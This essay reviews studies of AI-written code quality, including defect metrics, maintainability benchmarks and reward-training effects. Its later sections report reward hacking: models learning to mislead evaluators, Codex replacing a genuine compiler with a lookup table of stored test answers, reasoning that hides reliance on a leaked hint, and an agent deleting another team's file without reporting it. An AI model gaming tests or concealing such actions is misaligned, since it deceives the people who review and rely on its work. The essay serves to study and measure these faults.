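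Jellyfish's nearly flat revert rate is also compatible with many more reverts. The companies with the most frequent AI users merged 67% more pull requests per engineer than those with the fewest. If their revert rate was 8% higher, they had about 80% more reverts per engineer (1.67 × 1.08 = 1.80). An increase of 0.04 percentage points that amounts to 8% implies a baseline of about 0.5%, or one pull request in 200, so the rate could miss many faults that nobody reverts.

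Jellyfish's earlier *AI Use in Engineering Up 260% YoY* has the same weakness. It reports that bug-related pull requests made up 8–9% of the total whatever a company's level of AI adoption, and concludes that AI had no impact on quality. But if a company doubles its pull requests and the share stays at 8.5%, its bug-related pull requests double too. The share also depends on how much time the company spends on repairs, and would fall if developers ignored bugs to work on new features.

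Pull request size could explain part of CodeRabbit's result, because the company counted issues per pull request rather than per line. Faros found that the average pull request grew by 51.3% as teams adopted AI. If the AI-assisted pull requests in CodeRabbit's sample were larger by the same amount, they would have only about 11% more issues per line (1.68 ÷ 1.513 = 1.11). Reviewers have to deal with every issue, so the count per pull request is a reasonable measure of their workload, though a poor measure of the quality of each line.

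CodeRabbit also could not confirm who wrote the code, and assumed that pull requests without signs of AI were human work. If some of those developers had used AI without saying so, the measured difference between the two groups would probably be smaller than the real one. The AI-assisted group may also have contained harder tasks, which would exaggerate the difference.

### An increase that depends on the averaging

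Faros's figures are hard to reconcile even with each other. In the March data, monthly incidents rose by 57.9% and incidents per pull request by 242.7%. For a single company, that would mean pull requests had fallen by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46). Yet merged pull requests per developer rose by 16.2%.

This may be because Faros calculated a percentage change for each team. An average of such changes can differ greatly from the change in the total, as with the developers Demirer and colleagues studied. Suppose two teams each start with 10 incidents and 100 pull requests a month.

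| | Incidents after | Pull requests after | Change in incidents per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 20 | 50 | +300% |
| Team B | 10 | 200 | −50% |
| Both teams together | 30 | 250 | +20% |

The average of the two teams' changes is +125%, although incidents per pull request rose by only 20% overall. Different companies may also have supplied the data for different metrics, because Faros needed data from only six companies to report a metric. A typical company should therefore not expect its risk to rise by the reported 242.7%. Faros describes this figure as a rise in the probability that a merged pull request causes an incident, but incidents per pull request can also rise because of incidents that no recent change caused, such as a failure at a hosting provider.

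Faros' *The AI code quality mirage* (2026), updated in September, puts the rise in incidents per pull request much lower, at 14.5%, based on the latest 12 months of data. But monthly incidents were up 125.4% and bugs per pull request 43.9%, both larger increases than in March. Someone who looked only at incidents per pull request would conclude that the problem had nearly gone away, even though the staff who respond to incidents had more work.

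Some early problems appear to have eased. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (2026), from the testing company CircleCI's newsletter Confident Commit, reports on more than 22 million automated build and test runs from August 2026. The success rate for code on the main branch, the shared version that teams release from, had recovered from a five-year low. A successful run shows that the code passed the available tests, so it gives little evidence about faults that those tests do not cover.

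Studies that use the same denominator can still disagree. In March, Faros reported 54% more bugs per developer with high AI adoption, whereas Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer in Jellyfish's data. Study design is a more likely explanation for this difference. Faros compared each team with itself at different times, so its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed, such as a new product or stricter bug reporting. Chen and Stratton compared earlier adopters with later ones, which removes changes common to both groups, so their result is better evidence of what AI caused.

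### When fewer recorded faults mean more escaped ones

A defect count depends on how many faults exist and on how many of them people find. If the online shop's code gets slightly worse while its reviewers and testers struggle to keep up, the count may stay flat or even fall because they find a smaller share of the faults.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in the code | 20 | 25 |
| Share found before release | 60% | 40% |
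| Recorded faults | 12 | 10 |
| Escaped faults | 8 | 15 |

The number of faults reaching customers has almost doubled, but the shop's records show a 17% fall in faults, which a manager could easily present as an improvement. The records will show the damage only later, and only if customers report it.

The share of defects found may be falling at some companies. Faros reports that merges without any review rose by 31.3% in its earlier data and 76.3% in its later data. Confidence in AI-written code is also high. Faros cites a survey of 200 technology leaders by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, in which 94% rated AI-generated code above human code at the point of review and 78% said that production incidents had increased. Some experiments have shown that training an assistant on human approval can lower detection further.

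Better detection raises defect counts even when the code hasn't changed. Faros reports running an AI reviewer on 28 merged pull requests that people had already approved, and the AI flagged critical problems in every one. Either the original reviewers had missed a great deal or the AI flagged too much, and someone would have to check the findings to know which. In both cases, a company that installed such a tool would record far more defects the next day.

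A company can estimate the share it finds by having two people review the same sample of changes independently. If the first finds n₁ faults, the second finds n₂ and m of these are the same, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Suppose two reviewers each find 10 faults, and 4 of them are the same. The estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 4 = 25, so each reviewer found about 40%. Together they found 16 different faults, which leaves about 9 that neither noticed. The formula assumes that each reviewer is equally likely to find a fault whether or not the other found it. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious faults and miss the subtle ones, so the real total is probably higher. The underestimate is likely to be larger if both reviews come from the same AI model.

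Teams can also plant known faults in a copy of the code and count how many the usual checks catch. This avoids estimating the total number of faults, but planted faults may be easier to find than the ones an assistant produces by accident.

Newer changes have also had less time to fail, so comparing this month's recorded faults with last year's makes recent work look better. A company can correct for this by counting only the faults found within a fixed period after each merge, such as 90 days. A longer period catches more faults but delays the result. With a 30-day limit, the change that broke Firecrawl might have counted as sound, because its maintainer took 42 days to fix it.

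## Does AI-written code make the next change harder?

The undefined variable in Firecrawl crashed a program, so somebody could find and count it. Code that works but is awkward to build on never enters a defect count, however much it slows down the people who change it later. Researchers can measure this effect by giving the same worker the same later task, starting from each of two versions of the code, and comparing the results.

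### One task from two starting points

Suppose the online shop has two versions of its gift-card feature, one written by a developer and one by an AI agent, and now wants to let customers combine two gift cards in one order. The shop could give this task to the same agent twice, once with each version, and run the same hidden tests on both results. If the agent succeeds only with the developer's version, the AI-written code probably caused the failure, because everything else was the same.

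A single failure could be chance, so researchers need many pairs. The effect of the AI-written code is then

Δ = share of tasks solved from AI-written code − share solved from developers' code

If an agent solves 45 of 100 tasks from the first and 50 from the second, Δ is −5 percentage points.

Standard benchmarks don't compare how agents do on the same task starting from their own code versus developers' code. SWE-bench starts every task from developers' code, so agents never have to work with their own earlier changes. Other benchmarks let agents continue from their own code but don't repeat the later tasks from developers' code, so a failure could mean that the task was hard or that the earlier code was bad.

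### What agents inherit from themselves

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, built the SWE-Maintain benchmark around the paired comparison. They took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and prepared hidden tests for each change. They replayed the developers' own changes in order and kept a sequence only if the tests for earlier changes still passed at every step, except for a few tests that a later change deliberately made obsolete. So if an earlier test fails during the experiment, the agent's code must be responsible.

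Five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, attempted the tasks with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each system did the second and third tasks twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of its own, which produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Every task began in a fresh session, so only the code carried over.

The agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer new tasks when they built on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2), and all ten combinations of system and model did worse. Chance differences between runs don't explain this. On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the own-code run did 1.8 points better. It then fell behind by 4.0 points on the second task and 7.2 on the third.

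The gap is larger under a stricter standard, which requires an agent to solve the new task and leave all earlier tests passing.

| Later tasks | Pairs | From developers' code | From the agent's own code | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
| Agent's code already fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
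| Agent's code passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Same, without tasks already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

About two-thirds of the later tasks started with an inherited test failure, and the agents almost never repaired one. Those failures automatically count against the agents under the strict standard, but the agents also solved the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often when they inherited a failure.

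One example comes from a tool that reads lists of code changes. The first task was to make the tool accept a list as text. The developer's version wrapped the text so that the tool could read it like a file. Claude Code instead split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and its code failed the hidden tests. On the next task, Claude Code found its own line-splitting code and repeated the mistake in a second function. When it started from the developer's version, it solved this second task.

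When the inherited code passed all earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. To check whether this was because the agent's earlier changes had sometimes already done the next task, Pan and colleagues removed ten such tasks and 18 they couldn't check. The difference was then +2.7 points. They conclude that the debt agents leave to later agents is mainly failing tests, not code that is harder to work with.

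The result is a little less clear for the new task alone. In the same 619 pairs, agents solved the new task 1.1 percentage points less often when starting from their own code, with an interval from 3.8 points worse to 1.6 points better. They did better on the strict standard only because they broke earlier behaviour less often. Starting from their own code may therefore still make new tasks slightly harder for agents to solve.

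### Why so many tests were already failing

When the agents worked from their own code throughout, they solved only about 43% of first tasks on average, so more than half of the second tasks began with code that did not yet do what the first request asked. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no valid change on the preceding task. Many of the inherited failures are therefore requests that were never completed rather than working features that later broke.

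A company would usually notice that a request was unfinished before building on it. It would also normally keep the tests from earlier tasks in the project, where an agent could run them, whereas SWE-Maintain hides them. The two-thirds figure is therefore probably too high for a well-tested project, though it may be realistic for one without tests. More capable models would also complete more of the first tasks and leave fewer failures for later tasks.

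Some failures may reflect the benchmark more than the agents. The typical instruction was 24 words long, and 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched interfaces, which can happen when a test works only with the developer's particular design. But the agents' success rate on new tasks was also 4.4 points lower when the inherited code ran but gave wrong results.

Pan and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the code that passed all earlier tests. They measured six properties of the agent's earlier changes, including their size, their complexity, and how many other parts of the program depended on them. None predicted when an agent would fail a task that it could solve from the developers' code. There were only 36 such failures, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. For each standard deviation increase in the number of extra lines changed, the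 results are compatible with anything from half the odds of failure to 2.7 times the odds.

They did find that an agent's earlier changes helped when those changes touched functions the next task also needed. This overlap is of little use as a metric at delivery, because nobody knows yet which functions the next task will need.

### Code that passes its tests and still causes trouble

A similar experiment had a less reassuring result. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) deleted the contents of working functions in existing projects and asked agents to restore them. They kept a restored version only if it passed all the existing tests and did not already solve the next task, which was a real bug fix or improvement. The same agent then attempted that task starting from its own version and, separately, from the developers' original.

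The agents did worse with their own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points. Inherited test failures can't explain this, because both versions passed. The average drop, weighted by the number of tasks of each type, was about 5.5 points. It was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and smallest for bug fixes.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. Patel and colleagues used older models, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and some larger, professional projects. The models may also have seen the developers' original code in training, which would make it easier for them to extend. The results are also closer than they look, since Pan and colleagues' data are consistent with a drop of up to 3.8 points on the new task.

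Patel and colleagues found that neither the complexity nor the length of the two starting versions predicted which one would lead to failure. A better predictor was whether the agent had changed how the code handled invalid input or errors. When it had, the odds that only the developers' version would lead to success were 1.83 times as high (interval 1.15 to 2.92). For example, the shop's original function might stop with an error when a gift card has no expiry date, while the agent's version continues with an empty value. The existing tests don't include such a card, but the next feature relies on the error. An AI judge linked about a fifth of the failures it examined to differences of this kind, so most remain unexplained.

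Pan and colleagues describe an agent whose change passed the tests for two tasks in a row. The agent had to make a scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developer had defined replacements for some outdated terms across the whole file, but the agent corrected only the places that the task exercised. Code added later relied on the file-wide definitions, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task. In both studies, the clearest problems came from what the code did, including behaviour that no existing test covered.

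### Scoring the code itself

It would take much less work to predict future problems directly from the code. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measures how code changes as agents repeatedly extend it. Its 36 problems are divided into 196 stages, or checkpoints. In one problem, the agent writes a tool for searching Python files, then has to add support for other languages, more flexible patterns and automatic corrections. The instructions specify only what the program must do, so the agent chooses the internal design and has to work with it at every later checkpoint.

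Orlanski and colleagues calculate two scores. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already very complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly one plus the number of decisions in a function. Each function has a complexity mass:

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the mass of functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

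| Function | CC | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the card number | 4 | 9 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Deduct the balance | 6 | 16 | 6 × 4 = 24 |
| Complete the order | 12 | 25 | 12 × 5 = 60 |

Only the last function is above the threshold, so erosion is 60 ÷ (12 + 24 + 60), or 0.63. Splitting that function into two with CCs of 6 and 7 would reduce erosion to zero. The split might make the code easier to follow, or it might just divide the same hard-to-follow logic between two functions, so an agent or a developer could improve the score without improving the code.

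Verbosity is the share of lines that match a list of wasteful patterns or duplicate other code. If a 200-line program has 30 wasteful lines and 40 duplicated ones, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 60 ÷ 200, or 0.30. Like churn, verbosity is a share, so adding code that neither matches a listed pattern nor duplicates other code lowers it.

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models and compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects.

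| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Share in which erosion rose over time | 77% | 53% |

Verbosity rose in 75.5% of the agents' attempts. In one attempt by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its cyclomatic complexity (CC) rose from 13 to 92. Claude had written nearly identical code for each of seven options instead of one shared function.

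The human projects are only a rough baseline because people weren't given the same 36 problems, and a small new program may have a different structure from an established project. But the difference in verbosity is large. Only 18 of the 473 human projects were more verbose than the agents' average.

Asking for better code helped at the start. A prompt listing bad habits to avoid cut average erosion in GPT-5.5's code from 0.49 to 0.21 and verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code usually still got worse as the agent extended it, and the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. Across three models, this prompt and another that required a written plan raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%.

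Newer models have improved more on verbosity than on erosion. In the November 2026 results on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting had a verbosity of 0.158, below the average for the human projects, but its erosion was still 0.559. It passed every test at 16.3% of checkpoints, the highest share on the list but not much above GPT-5.5's 14.8%.

### Can messy code be harmless?

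SlopCodeBench shows agents' code getting worse, while SWE-Maintain shows no disadvantage in building on agents' code that passes its tests. These results conflict only if a worse score makes the next change harder, and SlopCodeBench's data show little sign that it does. Erosion was almost uncorrelated with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018) and weakly associated with that checkpoint's cost (0.167).

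The number of lines predicted both pass rate and cost better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502 respectively. A line count may therefore be a useful warning about the next task. Part of this association probably arises because bigger problems have both longer programs and harder later checkpoints. SlopCodeBench has no second starting point for comparison, so it can't separate the effect of the code from the difficulty of the task.

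SWE-Maintain can make that separation, but its sequences are short and its changes are small. The typical developer's change touched 17 lines outside the tests, in a project of about 1,700 lines. After two such changes, an agent would be working on a program that was still about 98% developers' code. In SlopCodeBench, agents write the whole program and extend it up to seven times. Duplicated or tangled code might make changes harder only after many such extensions, and an experiment with three tasks would be too short to show that.

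A longer paired experiment could settle this. At each SlopCodeBench checkpoint, for example, researchers could give the same agent the next task twice, once with its own program and once with a well-structured program that passes the same tests. If the gap between the two runs grew with each checkpoint, the structural scores would deserve more weight.

Both benchmarks also use AI agents to make the later changes. An agent can read four near-identical functions in seconds and update them all, while a person may miss one. So we can't tell from the agents' success whether people will find the code easy to change.

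### When people extend the code

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code written with AI assistance is harder for other developers to change. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a small Java web application, some with AI assistance and some without. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and added another feature without AI.

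Developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, compared with 173 minutes for those who inherited code written without AI. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.56), with an interval from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Final code quality was also similar, at 8.49 and 8.44 on CodeHealth, a ten-point scale that deducts points for structural problems.

This result is useful, but it doesn't rule out a substantial slowdown for the next developer. Borg and colleagues had calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. With 75, they had only about a 57% chance of detecting one. For code written by habitual AI users, their statistical model was consistent with anything from a 46% reduction in the next developer's time to a 33% increase.

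The times are imprecise too. Nearly half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced many recorded times with the participants' own estimates. Only a third of the developers assigned to the second phase submitted a working solution, so abandoned tasks could have biased the comparison, as in METR's second trial.

Borg and colleagues passed on only solutions that met the first task's acceptance tests, so their experiment resembles the part of SWE-Maintain in which agents also showed no disadvantage. This filtering may help explain why other researchers found more rework in open-source projects after Copilot arrived, since those projects received whatever contributors chose to submit. Jahan and colleagues heard from some developers who had used AI to make code easier to maintain and from others who had to redo the AI's work.

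The experiment took place in late 2024, before autonomous agents were common, and most participants used AI for suggestions or chat. A developer who accepts code a few lines at a time probably understands it better than one who merges an agent's finished change, and can probably fix more of its problems before another developer has to work on it.

Padding can also raise a quality score. One participant who relied heavily on AI added 10,788 lines to an application of about 2,500 lines, without adding any features beyond the task. Roughly 90% of the new lines were comments, tests and a large styling library. The solution received the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase because the score is an average weighted by file size, so a large amount of simple code raises it. The next developer would still have had far more code to search through.

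### Cost of change in a working team

A company rarely has two versions of the same feature to compare, so it needs a measure it can track in everyday work. Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Unintended Consequences*, recommends watching the cost of change, which he describes as a tax on every change to the software. Complicated changes take time but are achievable when this cost is low, while even simple ones can take weeks when it is high.

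Nobody can measure this directly, so Shore uses several indicators. The one he trusts most is the value-add percentage, the share of development effort spent on things the business wants, such as new features. The rest goes to work such as fixing bugs, handling incidents and releasing software by hand. As a head of engineering, he had managers check in with each team twice a week and note what it was working on and how many people were involved. These records were accurate to within a day or two, which he considers enough.

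He also suggests estimating future maintenance with a simple model in which each month of feature work creates some maintenance the next year and a smaller amount in each later year. Suppose a developer without AI finishes one feature a month, and each month of feature work requires 0.2 months of maintenance the next year and 0.1 months in each later year. With AI, the developer finishes 1.5 features a month, but each month of feature work creates twice as much maintenance.

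| Year | Features without AI | Features with AI | Value-add without AI | Value-add with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 18.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 74% | 56% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 8.2 | 67% | 46% |
| 5 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 61% | 39% |

The developer with AI produces more features than the one without in each of the first four years, so a count of features would show a problem only in the fifth. The value-add percentage is already much lower in the second year. The figures are invented, and even in this example AI comes out ahead over the five years, with 54 features against 46. Its lead would be larger if AI also made maintenance faster.

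In practice the signal is noisy. Shore found that trends took three to six months to appear, and he needed a year to be confident that his efforts to make code easier to change had worked. He expects serious damage from AI to show up sooner, because making code worse is easier than improving it, but three months may still be too short to see it.

The value-add percentage can also miss a slowdown in feature work. If tangled code makes every new feature take twice as long but causes no extra bugs, the team still spends the same share of its time on features. Shore also suggests watching how many tokens (the units of text that AI companies charge for) people use, which may help because he has heard that agents need fewer to change well-structured code. But token use also changes with new models, different prompts and people's growing familiarity with the tools, so he treats a rise only as a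 reason to investigate.

A company could supplement these indicators with a small paired test. It could take a feature that its developers built last year, have an agent rebuild it from the same request, and then have an agent make the next few real changes to each version. The company already has the tests for those changes, so it would need only extra computing time. It should use the same agent it uses in its work. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes by five agents and by people for 90 days and found that, on several measures, the agents differed more from one another than from people.

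## What hidden faults can reward training teach, and which measures expose them?

Agents may differ so much partly because their developers trained them on different scores. Training can leave a fault in place if the score doesn't detect it, or make the fault more common if the fault raises the score.

### How a score can teach a fault

Reward training adjusts a model so that attempts like its high-scoring ones become more likely. The score is a proxy reward, P. The true reward, T, is the value of the work to the people who use it or build on it, which usually costs too much to measure thousands of times. The difference is the scorer's error, E:

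P = T + E

E is positive when the scorer overrates the work. Training raises the average of P, and an increase in either T or E can raise it.

Suppose an AI company trains an assistant on tasks like the gift-card feature and scores it with automatic tests.

| Fault in the code | True reward | Proxy reward | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds fail, and a test checks refunds | Falls | Falls | The fault becomes rarer |
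| A dropped connection causes a double charge, and no test covers this | Falls | No change | Nothing discourages the fault |
| The code hides an error, so a test that should fail passes | Falls | Rises | The fault becomes more common |

Two attempts that pass every test earn the same reward, even if one of them would charge customers twice. Handling dropped connections also takes extra steps, so an attempt that handles them may be more likely to run out of time before it passes.

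In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) trained a model on maths problems and disguised each correct answer as a problem ID. Accuracy on the training problems rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems stagnated. The model could earn the reward by copying the ID, yet it still wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the ID.

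### Training that made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, by Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), reports the founding experiment on whether such training misleads people. It compares a model's work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that Lambert describes, on programming problems and on questions about long passages.

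The researchers did not have enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they first watched how people judged programs. People mostly wrote a few simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for a problem. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as well as people matched one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). To earn the true reward, a program had to pass all the tests for its problem, 34 on average.

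Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from both versions of the model without knowing which version had written each one. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct verdicts. For the questions, 35 evaluators read the model's argument for one of two answers and had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
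|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |
| Questions, general human preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the last one, the evaluators did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

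The evaluators were no less careful with the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. But the trained model's incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator wrote, while the earlier version's incorrect programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the earlier version's program failed at least one of the evaluator's tests but passed 58.3% of the full set.

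The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. The programs also had fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, such as reading past the end of a list. The model's arguments for wrong answers to the questions were more consistent and cited more convincing invented evidence.

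Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true reward. These models became correct more often, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This comparison is the study's most informative because the researchers changed the score but kept the training method.

### A challenge to the result, and later evidence

Errors in the experiment may explain much of this effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that, they argue, made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They acknowledge that this re-test is only partial, but think the bugs alone are serious enough to threaten the conclusions.

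So the 14.3-point rise in approval doesn't reliably estimate how human feedback changes an assistant. Even without the bugs, the programming result would show what a model can learn from two easy tests, a much weaker score than a developer would normally choose today. With only ten evaluators, that result was also barely significant (p = 0.049).

Later experiments have focused on test-based rewards, where researchers can detect cheating without human judges. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Thaman in which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. It also cites *Countdown-Code*, where only 1% of a model's initial training examples showed cheating, yet this was enough to prepare it for severe reward hacking when reinforcement learning began.

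These results support the idea that training can teach a model to cheat. But comparing a model before and after training doesn't isolate the effect of a flawed score, because training also makes the model more capable, and a more capable model can find more exploits. Repeating Wen and colleagues' comparison of two rewards without the bugs would avoid this problem.

### The gap between visible and hidden tests

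SpecBench measures how far a good test score can overstate the quality of a program. It has 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. For each one, an agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features. The main measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

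The online shop could use the same method. Its visible tests might check gift cards, discount codes and refunds separately, while a hidden test refunds a discounted order paid for with a gift card. The hidden test adds no new requirement if the specification requires the features to work together.

Zhao and colleagues tested Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode with since-replaced models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden scores was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. For each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

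In the most extreme example, Codex had to build a compiler, which translates a program into instructions a computer can run. Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the correct outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" recognised each test program and looked up the output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler. The procedure managing the run discarded it because the table passed more of the visible tests.

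| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of stored answers | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine early compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Program that does nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

The hypothetical case in the last row shows why the gap should be read alongside the hidden score, since a useless program can have no gap.

In this experiment, choosing among finished attempts by their visible scores was enough to favour the fake compiler, even though nobody trained a model. A company does something similar when it asks an agent for ten solutions and keeps the one that passes the most tests.

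More attempts can make the problem worse. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include with SpecBench, agents tried to speed up small components of AI software. The share of tasks with a faster component but no improvement in the full workload rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may not have been cheating, because the component may really have been faster but too small a part of the workload to matter.

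### Exploits and code that merely fits the tests

Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference a "reward hacking gap", but their examples include two different problems. One is the table of stored answers, an exploit whose only use is to pass the check. They found that such deliberate exploits were rare.

A more common problem was code that handled each feature separately but failed when a user combined them. In one database program, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping results each worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that came from a joined table. The program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the hidden ones. Each part did real work, and the agent may simply have been unable to design a database whose parts worked together.

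Showing agents more tests helps distinguish these explanations. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. The agents could evidently do most of the work once the tests required it. However, the gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. Zhao and colleagues suggest that those combinations were hard to build.

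A gap between visible and hidden test results can also appear when people supervise the work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, using a suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench, the compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have rejected, such as one that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The original suite contained only valid programs, so it could not expose this fault.

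MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes Thaman's finding that the agent's reasoning included an explicit rationale for the exploit in 72% of reward hacking episodes. But a missing rationale is weak evidence that no exploit occurred. Wang and colleagues had an AI monitor read the reasoning behind code that might depend on a leaked hint. The monitor's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was only about 10%. Their own method, which examines how each response would change the model's parameters, scored around 80%.

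Changing the hint revealed the true cases. If a program was correct with the right hint and wrong with a false one, it depended on the hint. This check works even when the reasoning looks entirely sound, but the person running it must know where the hint is.

### When tests pass but maintainers reject the code

Hidden tests can detect wrong behaviour, but they don't measure whether a project's maintainers would want the code. In March 2026, METR compared these two standards by having four active maintainers from three open-source projects review 296 AI-written patches (proposed code changes). The patches were written to solve problems from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that people have screened for unfair tests. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to check whether the tests rejected good work.

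The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, without knowing which patches came from people. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR used this figure as a baseline, so if maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model would score 50% (34 ÷ 68).

After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24.2 points lower under maintainer review than under the automatic tests. Some rejected patches did not follow the project's style or were too wordy. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the original problem.

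METR warns against treating this as a limit on what AI can do. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The review was also artificial in ways that could have favoured either side. Maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks and might have recognised some of the human patches, but METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the agents' patches easier to accept.

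The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from 2025, so the rejection rate does not describe today's agents. The study also offers weak evidence that the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance is widening. Test scores improved 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, as one might expect if developers were optimising for tests. But the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that had been the best available at their release.

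METR's result shows that the tests missed faults that mattered to maintainers. It doesn't show whether reward training caused those faults, because METR didn't compare models before and after that training.

### How often do current models cheat?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers newer models. It measures how often agents cheat while completing ordinary tasks, averaged across 25 scenarios. The last two rows and the figure for Claude come from Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

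| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table may be due to chance. According to Faisal, Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself.

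The tracker also counts faults outside code. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. A check of free space alone would have passed the work.

Cheating rates depend heavily on the situation. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. A company using a team of agents could therefore see far more cheating than tests of a single agent suggest.

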